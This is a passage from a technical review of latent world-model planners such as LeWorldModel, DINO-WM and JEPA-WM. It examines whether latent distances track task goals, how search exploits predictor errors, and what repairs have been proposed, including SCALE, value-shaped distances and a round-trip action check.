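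It is also uncertain whether a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. Commenters on *Safety Implications* disagreed about this for LeCun's modules. One thought that each module might become an optimiser to do its job well, while another was moderately optimistic that a world model built narrowly for prediction would remain a predictor. Bengio's answer depends on training that rewards only accuracy, and no one has tested it on a system capable enough to settle the question. In January 2026 his team was still researching how to build such a system.

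## Do latent states and distances keep what the goal is about?

Bengio's system would answer questions in words. The planners that researchers can test today only compare two latent states and treat a small distance between them as success. This works only if the distance depends on what the goal is about.

In the arm and block example, the objective can fail to reflect the block's position in three ways. The latent state may not contain the position, which value equivalence permits whenever no reward depends on the block. The state may contain the position but encode it in a form that only a complex decoder could extract. Or a simple decoder may be able to extract the position, but the position hardly affects the objective that the planner minimises.

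### Readable but nearly weightless

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, checked the second and third points separately. They froze LeWorldModel and DINO-WM and trained linear readouts on their latent states. On Push-T, the readouts predicted six numbers: the positions of the pusher and the block, and the sine and cosine of the block's angle. The readouts explained on average 92 per cent of the variation in these numbers from LeWorldModel's latent states and 87 per cent from DINO-WM's.

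A successful readout proves that the information is present, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is missing, because a better decoder might find it. In Cube, the readouts recovered almost everything from LeWorldModel's latent states except the gripper's rotation. For one of the two numbers that describe this rotation, the linear readout did worse than guessing the average every time, and a small nonlinear network failed too.

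Hu and colleagues then took pairs of recorded frames and compared the squared distance between the two latent states with the squared distance between the two true states. They measured the rank correlation between these distances, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On Push-T it was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM, so LeWorldModel's distances were less informative even though its states were more readable.

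A latent state with two coordinates is enough to see how this can happen. One coordinate holds the arm's position and has a variance of 1 across the recordings. The other holds the block's position, shrunk by a factor of ten, so its variance is 0.01. Hu and colleagues define the metric leverage of a direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random latent states, and show that it is twice the variance λ:

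E[(c − c′)²] = 2λ

The arm's coordinate has a leverage of 2 and the block's has 0.02, about 1 per cent of the total. This doesn't make a linear decoder less accurate, since it only has to multiply the block's coordinate by ten.

The planner has no such decoder. Put the goal at (0, 0). One plan delivers the block exactly but leaves the arm half a standard deviation from its place in the photograph, for a squared latent distance of 0.5² = 0.25. Another plan places the arm exactly but leaves the block three standard deviations away, for a squared distance of 0.3² = 0.09. The planner picks the second plan and fails to deliver the block. The correlation between latent distance and block distance is 0.01 here, and Hu and colleagues prove that it can get arbitrarily close to 0 while a linear decoder still recovers the block perfectly.

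### Training the distance, and training only the readout

That proof shows what is possible, and doesn't show that LeWorldModel works this way. To test whether the distance matters for planning, Hu and colleagues trained a modified version called SCALE. It adds a term to LeWorldModel's loss:

L = 1 − correlation(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖²)

Here q is the list of true task variables that the simulator logs, each rescaled to the same spread. Each training step computes the correlation over 4,096 pairs of frames. After training, the planner still works from images alone.

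A control, Aux, uses the same true states, but only to make them readable from the latent state. A small network predicts q from the latent state, and its errors train both that network and the encoder. If readable states were enough for good planning, Aux should do as well as SCALE.

Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation between latent and true distance, then the percentage of successful trials. The success rates are averages over five search budgets, ranging from 30 to 9,000 candidate evaluations per plan. The search uses an improved variant of the cross-entropy method.

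| Task | LeWorldModel | Aux | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 / 63.9 | 0.18 / 69.1 | 0.77 / 68.3 | 0.70 / 51.7 |
| Reacher | 0.18 / 78.8 | 0.17 / 80.0 | 0.53 / 81.4 | 0.46 / 73.3 |
| Cube | 0.00 / 64.3 | 0.03 / 68.4 | 0.56 / 70.8 | 0.46 / 62.5 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 / 82.5 | 0.41 / 83.3 | 0.77 / 92.7 | 0.85 / 98.2 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 / 80.9 | 0.52 / 78.7 | 0.80 / 83.4 | 0.50 / 90.4 |

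SCALE beat LeWorldModel on every task, and Aux barely changed the correlations. The Two-Room results best support Hu and colleagues' interpretation. The dot's position there was already almost perfectly readable, so Aux could add little and gained less than a point, while SCALE gained ten.

Push-T fits less well. Aux, with a correlation of only 0.18, did slightly better than SCALE, and DINO-WM had the worst success rate despite a correlation of 0.70. Aux gained 5.2 points on Push-T and 4.1 on Cube, the two tasks where LeWorldModel's readouts had left something out, and almost nothing on the others. So a fact that is missing or blurred in the latent state also lowers success, and adding it can help even when the overall distance hardly changes.

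DINO-WM's poor result on Push-T probably comes from its predictor, whose rollout error there was eight times LeWorldModel's on a scale that allows for the size of each latent space. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that keeps the two sources of trouble apart. Among M candidate plans, the one with the lowest latent cost can end further from the goal than the best candidate, in squared true distance, by at most

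2s√(M(1 − ρ)) + a term that grows with the rollout error,

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' squared true distances to the goal and ρ is the correlation between the latent and true versions of those distances. If both the correlation and the rollouts are perfect, the planner picks the best candidate. But the guarantee fades quickly. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the chosen plan may still be 2√3, or about 3.5, standard deviations worse than the best. A high average correlation says little about the one plan that comes out on top.

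### A low correlation that comes from distant pairs

Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced the figure of 0.13 for LeWorldModel on Push-T but interpret it differently. They re-rendered 4,000 real scenes, changing only the pusher's position, the block's position, or the block's angle. They then compared how far the latent state moved with the typical distance between two unrelated scenes, which was 19.7.

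Moving the block by one pixel shifted the latent state by 0.82, and moving the pusher by one pixel shifted it by 0.28. The block therefore has about three times the weight of the pusher, the opposite of the two-coordinate example. Putting the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99 per cent of the squared distance between the two scenes. Doing the same with the pusher's position reproduced 44 per cent. The percentages sum to more than 100 because latent distances aren't additive over large changes.

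The latent distance rises quickly as the block moves and then flattens out. When the block has moved 16 pixels, the latent state is already 59 per cent as far away as an unrelated scene, and at 32 pixels it is 88 per cent as far. Beyond that, the distance is about the same for a block a little too far away as for one on the other side of the canvas. Two random frames usually lie in this flat region, so ranking such pairs by latent distance is close to arbitrary, which lowers the overall correlation. The correlation was 0.57 among the 0.1 per cent of pairs whose true states are closest, 0.41 among the closest 5 per cent, and 0.11 among the rest.

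The saturation is related to the shape of the encoding. As the block moves, the direction in which the latent state shifts keeps turning. After 4 pixels it still points almost the same way as at the start, but after 32 pixels little of the original direction is left. The block's position also takes up many directions at once, 52 of the roughly 101 that LeWorldModel actually uses. Removing or strengthening "the block direction" is therefore impossible, because there isn't one. (This doesn't stop an attacker from altering a single goal image, which is what the rest of their study is about.)

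I would not read this as a refutation, and a correlation of 0.41 is not high. The claim that the block's pose barely influences LeWorldModel's distance is wrong for Push-T, but the claim that the distance is a poor guide still holds beyond short range. One canvas pixel is about 2.3 of the units in which the benchmark measures success, so the 20-unit tolerance is about 9 pixels, and the distance has largely flattened by the time the block is 80 units away.

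Together, the two studies are consistent with a planner that does well near the end of a task but has little to guide it at the start. This fits the collapse in LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T when Fu and colleagues moved the goal from 25 to 100 steps away, although the prediction error that accumulates over longer rollouts may also contribute. It also explains why SCALE gained only four points on Push-T, where most goals are near, despite a large rise in the overall correlation. Bhosikar and colleagues analysed the geometry of only Push-T, so nobody knows yet whether saturation also explains the correlation of 0.00 on Cube.

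### When training must recover the true variables

Measurements like these describe particular trained networks. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) instead study when training determines what the encoder learns. LeJEPA is a training method that combines SIGReg with a term that pulls the latent states of related images together. LeWorldModel adds a predictor and actions.

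Their world consists of N true variables z, such as a position, an angle or the brightness of a lamp. The variables are independent of each other and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. From one moment to the next, every variable moves a little towards its average and picks up some noise:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

The correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1, and η is Gaussian noise. An unknown and possibly very complicated process g turns z into an image, and the encoder f turns the image into a latent state. Only the combination h(z) = f(g(z)) matters. Training minimises

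E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², with h(z) distributed as an isotropic Gaussian.

Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches this minimum only if its latent state is h(z) = Qz, where z is the vector of true variables and Q is a rotation or a reflection.

The argument relies on splitting any feature the encoder might compute into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. For Gaussian variables, the correlation between one moment and the next is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 and contributes 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss. A feature whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855 and contributes 0.29. Any nonlinear distortion of the true variables therefore increases the loss, so training removes it.

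The result degrades gradually if training gets close to the minimum without reaching it. Conversely, among worlds with independent variables, an unchanging distribution and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every best encoder is linear. The proof also assumes the linear drift in the equation for z′. Klindt and colleagues point out that Gaussian variables could instead follow a rule that flips the sign of small values at each step, which the proof wouldn't cover. They had a proof assistant check the theorems, taking some standard lemmas as given, so the remaining doubt is about the assumptions.

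### Which goals a rotation leaves intact

A rotation doesn't change the distance between two points. So if the theorem applies, the squared distance between a predicted latent state and a goal embedding equals the squared distance between the true variables, and a linear readout can recover every variable. This seems to resolve all three concerns about the arm and the block.

But SIGReg's equal spread gives every true variable the same weight in the latent distance, so the lamp counts as much as the block even when the goal is only about the block. Suppose the world has 192 independent variables, the encoder recovers them perfectly, and the task depends on six. The calculation in Hu and colleagues' proof then gives a correlation of √(6/192), or about 0.18, between the latent distance and the distance that matters. An encoder that met the theorem's guarantee exactly would therefore score about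 as badly on their test as LeWorldModel did on Push-T. The match is probably a coincidence, because Push-T has far fewer than 192 variables to recover.

The planning result has the same limit. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the latent space gives exactly the same actions as planning with the true variables, provided that the cost is rotation-invariant, meaning ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every rotation R. Taken literally, this means the cost can depend on a state only through its distance from the origin. Distance to a goal image also works, because the encoder rotates the state and the goal together. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls the condition strong. It excludes, for example, a cost on the block's position alone. Suppose the block's position is 1, the arm's is 3, and the cost is the square of the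 first coordinate, which is meant to hold the block's position. If the encoder has turned the two axes by 45 degrees, the first coordinate holds (1 + 3)/√2 ≈ 2.83, so the cost is 8 instead of 1.

So the theorem covers goals that concern the whole scene, but a goal that concerns only the block, or a guardrail that concerns only a cup, needs something more. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain that no rule about the distribution of latent states can undo the rotation, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every side. Their method instead uses which parts of the observation each variable affects. If position changes one sensor and colour another, there are two dependencies. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate affects both sensors, which makes four. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. They prove that this recovers the individual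 variables, up to their order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and the effects don't cancel by accident.

I doubt raw camera images often meet that condition. Over a whole set of recordings, the horizontal and vertical positions of one block would change much the same pixels. Even a perfect separation returns unnamed variables, so somebody still has to identify which of them represent the block.

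### An arm that moves on purpose

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory by training encoders on camera images of Reacher, an arm whose true variables are its two joint angles. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes, the angles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the latent state if successive views were highly correlated, but 67 per cent if the correlation was only 0.3.

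The second set of images came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy steered the arm towards targets. For these images the figure never exceeded 50 per cent, and for frames one or two steps apart the linear fit was worse than a constant. Plans that followed a straight line in this latent space moved the real joints along longer paths, whereas the Gaussian encoder's plans were about as good as those made from the true angles.

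The test doesn't isolate a cause, as they acknowledge. A purposeful arm visits some poses far more than others, its two joints move at different speeds, and angles wrap around, so any of these could explain the result. The result also seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose linear readouts recovered the sines and cosines of Reacher's joint angles from LeWorldModel almost perfectly. The two findings probably differ because the theorem assumes an encoder with only as many outputs as there are true variables, while LeWorldModel has 192 numbers for two joints and can hold much else besides the angles. The leverage argument applies to this situation, in which the angles are readable but share the latent state with a lot of other information.

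Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, which is awkward because robots mostly learn from recordings of someone doing a task. In a second experiment, an encoder with fewer outputs than the world had variables preserved some combinations of those variables well and dropped the rest. Which combinations an encoder will preserve is an open question. If the felt on the block is among those dropped, no later adjustment to the distance can recover it.

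### Shaping the distance

Since ordinary training doesn't ensure a useful distance, several groups train for one. They differ in what the distance should mean.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, want it to mean time. The agent pays 1 for every step on which it hasn't reached the goal, and training makes the negative distance between two latent states approximate the value of that task, so that

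‖enc(s) − enc(g)‖ ≈ 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each step still needed.

They learn this distance from recordings of random movement, using the last frame of each recording and random other frames as goals. The loss penalises estimates that are too long far more than estimates that are too short, so the distance tends towards that of the fastest route in the data rather than the average one.

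In a square space divided by a wall with a door, the agent with a value-shaped encoder succeeded in 63 per cent of trials with small steps when it used an ordinary distance, and in 71 per cent when it used a quasi-distance, which may differ between going and coming back. A JEPA trained in the usual way succeeded in 55 per cent. In a maze, the success rates were 49 per cent with the ordinary distance, 63 per cent with the quasi-distance and 54 per cent for the usual JEPA. Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training made the value-shaped versions worse, which suggests that training an encoder to predict well conflicts with training it to measure progress well.

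Value-shaped distances saturate too. With γ = 0.9, a state 3 steps from the goal has a distance of 2.7 and one 13 steps away has 7.5. But 30 steps gives 9.6 and 40 steps gives 9.9, a difference that noise can easily hide. Destrade and colleagues use a γ closer to 1, so their distances saturate farther from the goal, but they still list saturation as one reason the distances are unreliable for distant states. They also say the method is biased in stochastic environments.

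Mylonas and Spyropoulos keep the encoder and the world model frozen and train a small adapter that transforms latent states just before the planner compares them. In their DotWall environment, a ball near the wall can look close to a goal on the other side, even though the only route there first leads away from the goal and through a doorway. Without the adapter, the planner got the ball into the other room in 6 of 25 trials.

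They start with the ball near the goal, where the unadapted cost works, and collect successful trajectories. In a successful trajectory, a later observation is usually closer to the goal than an earlier one, so the adapter learns to give it a lower cost:

loss = max(0, m + cost(later) − cost(earlier))

If the margin m is 0.1, and the later observation has a cost of 0.5 and the earlier one 0.4, the loss is 0.2, and training lowers the later cost relative to the earlier one. The starting positions then move gradually outwards, and the improved cost guides each new round. Over 50 trials with goals not used in training, success rose from 54 to 98 per cent, and the ball reached the other room in 24 of 25 trials. In PointMaze, success rose from 82 to 96 per cent.

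SCALE's target is different again, because it is the straight-line distance between true states, which ignores the wall. In single training runs on PointMaze, success was 80 per cent without the SCALE term, 92 per cent with a small weight on it, and 75 per cent with a large one. The small weight presumably helped by giving the ball's position more influence, and the large one may have hurt because the target ignores the wall.

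All of these repairs require something that the goal image was supposed to make unnecessary. SCALE and Aux need the true state of the world for every training frame, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A designer must also choose which state variables to include. Adding velocities and redundant variables to SCALE's list changed little, but every list that Hu and colleagues tried already contained the objects relevant to the task. Mylonas and Spyropoulos need a signal that the agent has succeeded, which is effectively a reward, and the ability to start the agent wherever they choose. Destrade and colleagues need the least, only the order of frames and a rule that time is what matters. However, their rule treats every aspect of the goal frame as part of the goal, and in the maze they also give the encoder the agent's velocity.

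The labels are needed only in training and may serve many goals afterwards, so they take less work than they seem to. But they put the designer back in the position of someone writing a reward function.

### An experiment that would decide it

Both sides in the argument over LeWorldModel rely on correlations over pairs of recorded frames. But a planner chooses among a few hundred outcomes, all reachable from one start, by comparing each with one goal. Hu and colleagues' bound describes this same situation.

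The deciding test would be to execute those candidate plans in the environment, encode the resulting images, and check whether the latent cost ranks the plans in the same order as the true distance to the goal. Using actual outcomes keeps the predictor's errors from affecting the result. Repeating the test with goals 25, 50 and 100 steps away would show at what range saturation starts to make the rankings worse. If the rankings agree at short range but not further out, a planner with subgoals could use the existing latent distance, and the case for state labels would be much weaker.

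The goals would have to vary as well. Block position is an easy case, since any good predictor has to track it. A harder set would include goals about a small part of the scene, the felt side of the block, and a cup that must stay where it is. SCALE and competing methods would be trained on labels that omit those variables. If the distance still ranked outcomes correctly for an unlabelled variable, that would be good evidence that latent states keep the information goals depend on, even without labels for it.

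## Does stronger optimisation find plans that only the model thinks are good?

Testing a latent distance on images the agent actually reached deliberately excludes the predictor's errors. A planner can score only predicted states, so a plan can score well because it is good or because the predictor is wrong about it, and the search keeps both kinds of plan.

### How a search selects errors

Suppose almost every push the planner considers would leave the block at a true cost of 4, and one good push would bring it down to 2. The predictor estimates the cost of most pushes exactly, but it underestimates one push in a thousand by 3 and overestimates another one in a thousand by 3. Its errors average zero and its mean absolute error is only 0.006, so it would do very well on an ordinary test.

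If the planner considers 100 pushes, there is about a 10 per cent chance that an underestimated one is among them, so it usually picks the good push. If it considers 9,000, it almost certainly finds an underestimated push with a predicted cost of 1 and picks that instead, and the block ends at an actual cost of 4. The overestimated pushes don't compensate, because the planner never picks them.

*Search or Scoring?* gives the general rule, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. The predicted cost of a plan a is the cost of its real outcome plus an error:

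c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

If N plans are equally good in reality and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the plan with the lowest predicted cost looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). With σ = 0.5, that is 1.7 for 300 plans and 2.1 for 9,000. Only the part of the error that varies between plans matters, because an error common to all of them doesn't change their ranking.

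The formula assumes a fixed set of plans, so it may understate the problem for the cross-entropy method, which samples each round of plans near the best-scoring plans from the previous round. If a few overrated plans score best in one round, the next round contains many more like them. Planners that follow the gradient of the objective have a similar weakness. *CriticJEPA* (2026) ran one from 720 states for up to 90 steps. The predicted error kept falling, but the gap between the prediction and the executed result grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

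*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that exploitable errors exist even one step ahead, using 10,000 recorded steps from each environment. For a substantial share of steps in several environments, a search near the recorded action found another action whose forecast was closer to the recorded outcome than the recorded action's own forecast. In the simulator, these alternative actions led to different outcomes. Byrnes made a similar argument about a learned cost network, but here the cost is a plain distance and the error is in the predictor.

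### The answers of 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own learned model of a game, and it found behaviour that scored well in the model but failed in the real game.

One answer from the same year was to plan with an ensemble of predictors, because a plan that exploits a quirk of one network rarely gets a low cost from the others. If five networks give a plan costs of 1, 4, 4, 5 and 4, its average cost is 3.6, so the planner is less likely to choose that plan than if it used only the first network.

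Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, applied the idea to agents that learn only from recordings and so can't discover their mistakes by acting. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), MOPO penalises imagined trajectories where the model is uncertain, while MOReL builds a pessimistic version of the model and optimises the policy within it.

These remedies work only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. The members of an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction if they learned from the same faulty data.

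### Executing the plan after every round

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, looked for this effect in released joint-embedding planners. They call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's forecast but fails when the agent carries it out. The term comes from image classifiers. They optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks against one such classifier, which then labelled the picture a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99.

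Tian and colleagues began with DINO-WM on Wall, where an agent must pass through a door into the next room, and LeWorldModel on Cube and TwoRoom. The cross-entropy planner drew 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they executed the current plan from the starting point in the simulator and compared its predicted cost with its true cost, which is the same latent distance computed from the image the agent actually reached.

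On Wall, with 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the median true cost rose after round 11. Success fell only slightly on Cube, from 68 to 64 per cent, and on TwoRoom, from 80 to 77 per cent.

They then ran thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. These added MPPI, a planner that averages its candidates with more weight on those that score better, and JEPA-WM, a model with the same image encoder as DINO-WM but a different predictor. For each combination, they counted the problems that the plan solved after at least one round and calculated the share of those that the final plan failed. The last two columns of the table give the final plan's success rate without replanning, first for the planner alone and then with a repair called the round-trip check.

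| Model and task | Planner | Solved after some round | Lost by the end | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
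| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 178 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 48 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
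| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and Tian and colleagues regard them as sound.

The count is somewhat biased towards finding losses, because a planner can solve a problem in any of 30 rounds but must still have it solved at the end. A plan that ends near the edge of the tolerance may pass after one round and fail after the next by chance. Tian and colleagues note that the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case they could compare, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. This is weak evidence, because predicted cost falls during the search anyway. The rising true cost is better evidence that the search abandoned good plans for ones the model overrated.

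### The failures look like successes

A planner could reject adversarial plans if they could be detected from the model's own output. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that the planner had solved at some point. They measured the chance that a score ranks a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the predicted cost, this chance was 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. For the distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data, it was 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

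The planner chose the adversarial plans because their predicted endings look like the goal, so those endings also look like the training data. On Cube, 95 per cent of these plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real frame is, and on Wall all but one did.

The actions were slightly more informative on Wall, where some adversarial plans use movements larger than any in the training data. Limiting every movement to the range in that data reduced losses from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, only 3 per cent of the actions were out of range, and the limit left losses at 16 per cent. The planner had combined ordinary movements into a sequence whose outcome the predictor got wrong.

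### The mislabelled data behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. DINO-WM receives the agent's position along with the camera image. In the released Wall recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position for each action. Its error on held-out recordings was normal and did not reveal the mistake, which showed up when the planner chose actions that were too large.

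Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions reduced the losses from 52 to 5 per cent and raised the success rate from 39 to 82 per cent. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached a success rate of only 42 per cent on a smaller set of 50 problems.

The most dramatic result therefore comes from an error that better data would remove. Four of the seven bad combinations are on Wall, although Tian and colleagues traced the cause only for DINO-WM. The other three involve LeWorldModel on Cube and Reacher, where there is no known labelling error. The 16 to 17 per cent lost on Cube is probably a fairer estimate of the loss with sound data, though the losses on Reacher were much larger.

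The Wall case also shows why an ensemble may not help much. Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors and penalised plans on which the five disagreed. This raised success on Wall to only 61 per cent, compared with 82 per cent from corrected labels, presumably because all five networks had learned the same wrong rate.

### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan comes with the actions that are supposed to produce its result, so the planner can compare the two. Tian and colleagues train a small network g that takes two successive latent states and estimates what the agent did between them. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states and measure how far the estimate is from the planned actions:

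r(a) = average over t of ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

These models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in block t. The states before and after a block can reveal only this sum, because moving two units at the first step and then standing still ends in the same place as standing still until the last step and then moving two units. On TwoRoom, a network given only these two states explained 96 per cent of the variation in the sums, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average did. An earlier method, ACID, tried to recover each action. With that target, the success rate on Wall was 64 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the sums.

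The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus λr(a), where r(a) is the mismatch between a plan and its own forecast, and λ puts the two terms on the same scale. Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a mismatch of 0.1, and an adversarial plan has a cost of 0.6 and a mismatch of 0.9. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.1 and 1.5, so the planner now chooses the good plan. The check can work without identifying every adversarial plan, as long as λr(a) is higher for adversarial plans than for good ones by more than the difference in predicted cost that wrongly favours them.

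The gains are largest where the planner had been losing the most performance, except on Reacher, where the agent applies torques to joints and their effects don't simply add up within a block. Training the extra network took 4.5 minutes on Wall and 15 on Cube, and using it added 0.2 to 3.1 per cent to the planning time.

The check reduces model exploitation but does not eliminate it. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent. The planner minimises the mismatch along with the original objective, so a longer search can also find plans to which the checking network wrongly assigns a low mismatch. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, one of the sound combinations, the check lowered success from 67 to 52 per cent, and Tian and colleagues advise leaving such planners unchanged.

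### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, looks like another consistency check. It keeps LeWorldModel frozen and adds a second term to the latent cost. A small decoder turns the last two predicted latent states into numbers, such as positions, and the planner compares these with those for the goal. Across four tasks with 100 trials each, LEAP succeeded in 94.8 per cent of trials on average, compared with 77.5 per cent for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method.

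Most of that gain comes from parts of LEAP other than the decoder term. In a comparison with 50 trials per task, LEAP reached 96.5 per cent, LEAP without the decoder term reached 91.0, and the cross-entropy planner reached 77.0, so the other parts account for 14 of the 19.5 points. LEAP starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on recordings, refines it by following the gradient, and finally limits the actions to the allowed range.

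The decoder and the latent cost use the same forecast, so the decoder can't detect a plan for which the whole forecast is wrong. The decoder also needs the goal as numbers, which a photograph doesn't provide.

A simpler use of recordings in *Search or Scoring?* suggests the same. On 168 new tasks from Metaworld, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, the method retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the hand's current and goal positions. Letting the world model choose among them solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging them without the model solved 127. The comparison favours averaging, because much of its advantage over planners that start from the same recordings comes from placing the hand, and the retrieval already uses the hand's goal position. But the model's choice was also hardly better than chance. It solved 50 to 52 per cent of the tasks, and a random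 choice from the 30 would have solved 45 per cent.

### The case for more search

Stronger search often helps. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran JEPA-WM on Push-T and found that success with a single plan rose from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent when they increased the number of candidates per plan from 320 to 9,000. With 320 candidates, the search rarely found any plan that worked, so the quality of the score hardly mattered.

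*Search or Scoring?* separates search failures from scoring failures using a known solution, usually the recorded actions that led to the goal image. A failure is a search failure if the model assigns this solution a lower cost than every candidate, and a scoring failure if it assigns a failing candidate a lower cost than the solution. On the official Push-T episodes, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. On Metaworld, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures.

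On Metaworld, the latent distance worked well on the images that the robot reached, ranking a successful plan ahead of a failed one 94 per cent of the time, but it did so only 54 per cent of the time on forecasts. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks but did not clearly increase successes, which fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a gain that could be chance. On Push-T, the same increase in search size raised successes from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM.

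In a further test, storing the weights of DINO-WM's predictor at lower precision made its forecasts worse, while the tasks and planner stayed the same. Scoring failures made up 22 per cent of the Push-T failures at full precision, 80 per cent at 6 bits and all of them at 3 bits. Whether a planner is safe to strengthen can therefore depend on the model.

The two studies' results on Wall are compatible, though they look opposite because *Search or Scoring?* counts 19 of 25 failures there as search failures. The studies used different problems, but both kinds of failure can also occur in the same search. For example, a planner may abandon a working plan with a predicted cost of 0.5 for an adversarial one at 0.3, and never sample a path through the door that the model would have scored at 0.1.

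*IMWM* (2026) also gives evidence against attributing planning failures to the model. It replaced the learned predictor with the real environment and kept the same cost function and search budget. The planner barely improved, and did worse on one task. Its remaining failures came from the search.

Zhang and Li's results don't fully support the score either. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, the lowest-cost plan in the last round of the large search succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, the same as a plan drawn at random from that round. All the plans in that round had passed the same selection, so the remaining differences in their costs may be mostly error. In PointMaze, the last round contained at least one successful plan in over 90 per cent of episodes, but the lowest-cost plan succeeded in 75.7 per cent. Zhang and Li trained two new scorers that ranked fixed sets of plans better than the latent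 distance did, but neither raised the success rate.

Replanning repairs much of the damage, because the agent soon sees that it hasn't reached the goal. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze runs with the large search, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 per cent. Tian and colleagues found that DINO-WM solved 88 per cent of the Wall problems with two plans, and 89 per cent with the check. The released settings for replanning stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans deteriorate, so part of the recovery comes from searching less. On Cube, replanning alone reached 70 per cent, and replanning with the check reached 81. In these benchmarks, a bad plan usually leaves the agent somewhere it can continue from, but replanning can't undo a mistake such as a robot arm knocking over a cup of coffee.

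### MuZero and other agents that keep learning

In all of these planning experiments, the model stayed fixed while the planner searched it, so failed plans never became training data. MuZero and Dreamer keep acting and training on the results, so if a model error leads them to choose bad actions, the next round of training should correct it.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far this correction extends. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The errors were near zero for short sequences and grew with length, even for the actions the agent would choose.

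Another experiment covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, ranked by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. Training thus corrects the model near the agent's current behaviour, and a search that goes further relies on untested predictions.

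MuZero's search has a protection that its designers took over from AlphaZero, where its purpose was to save time. At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

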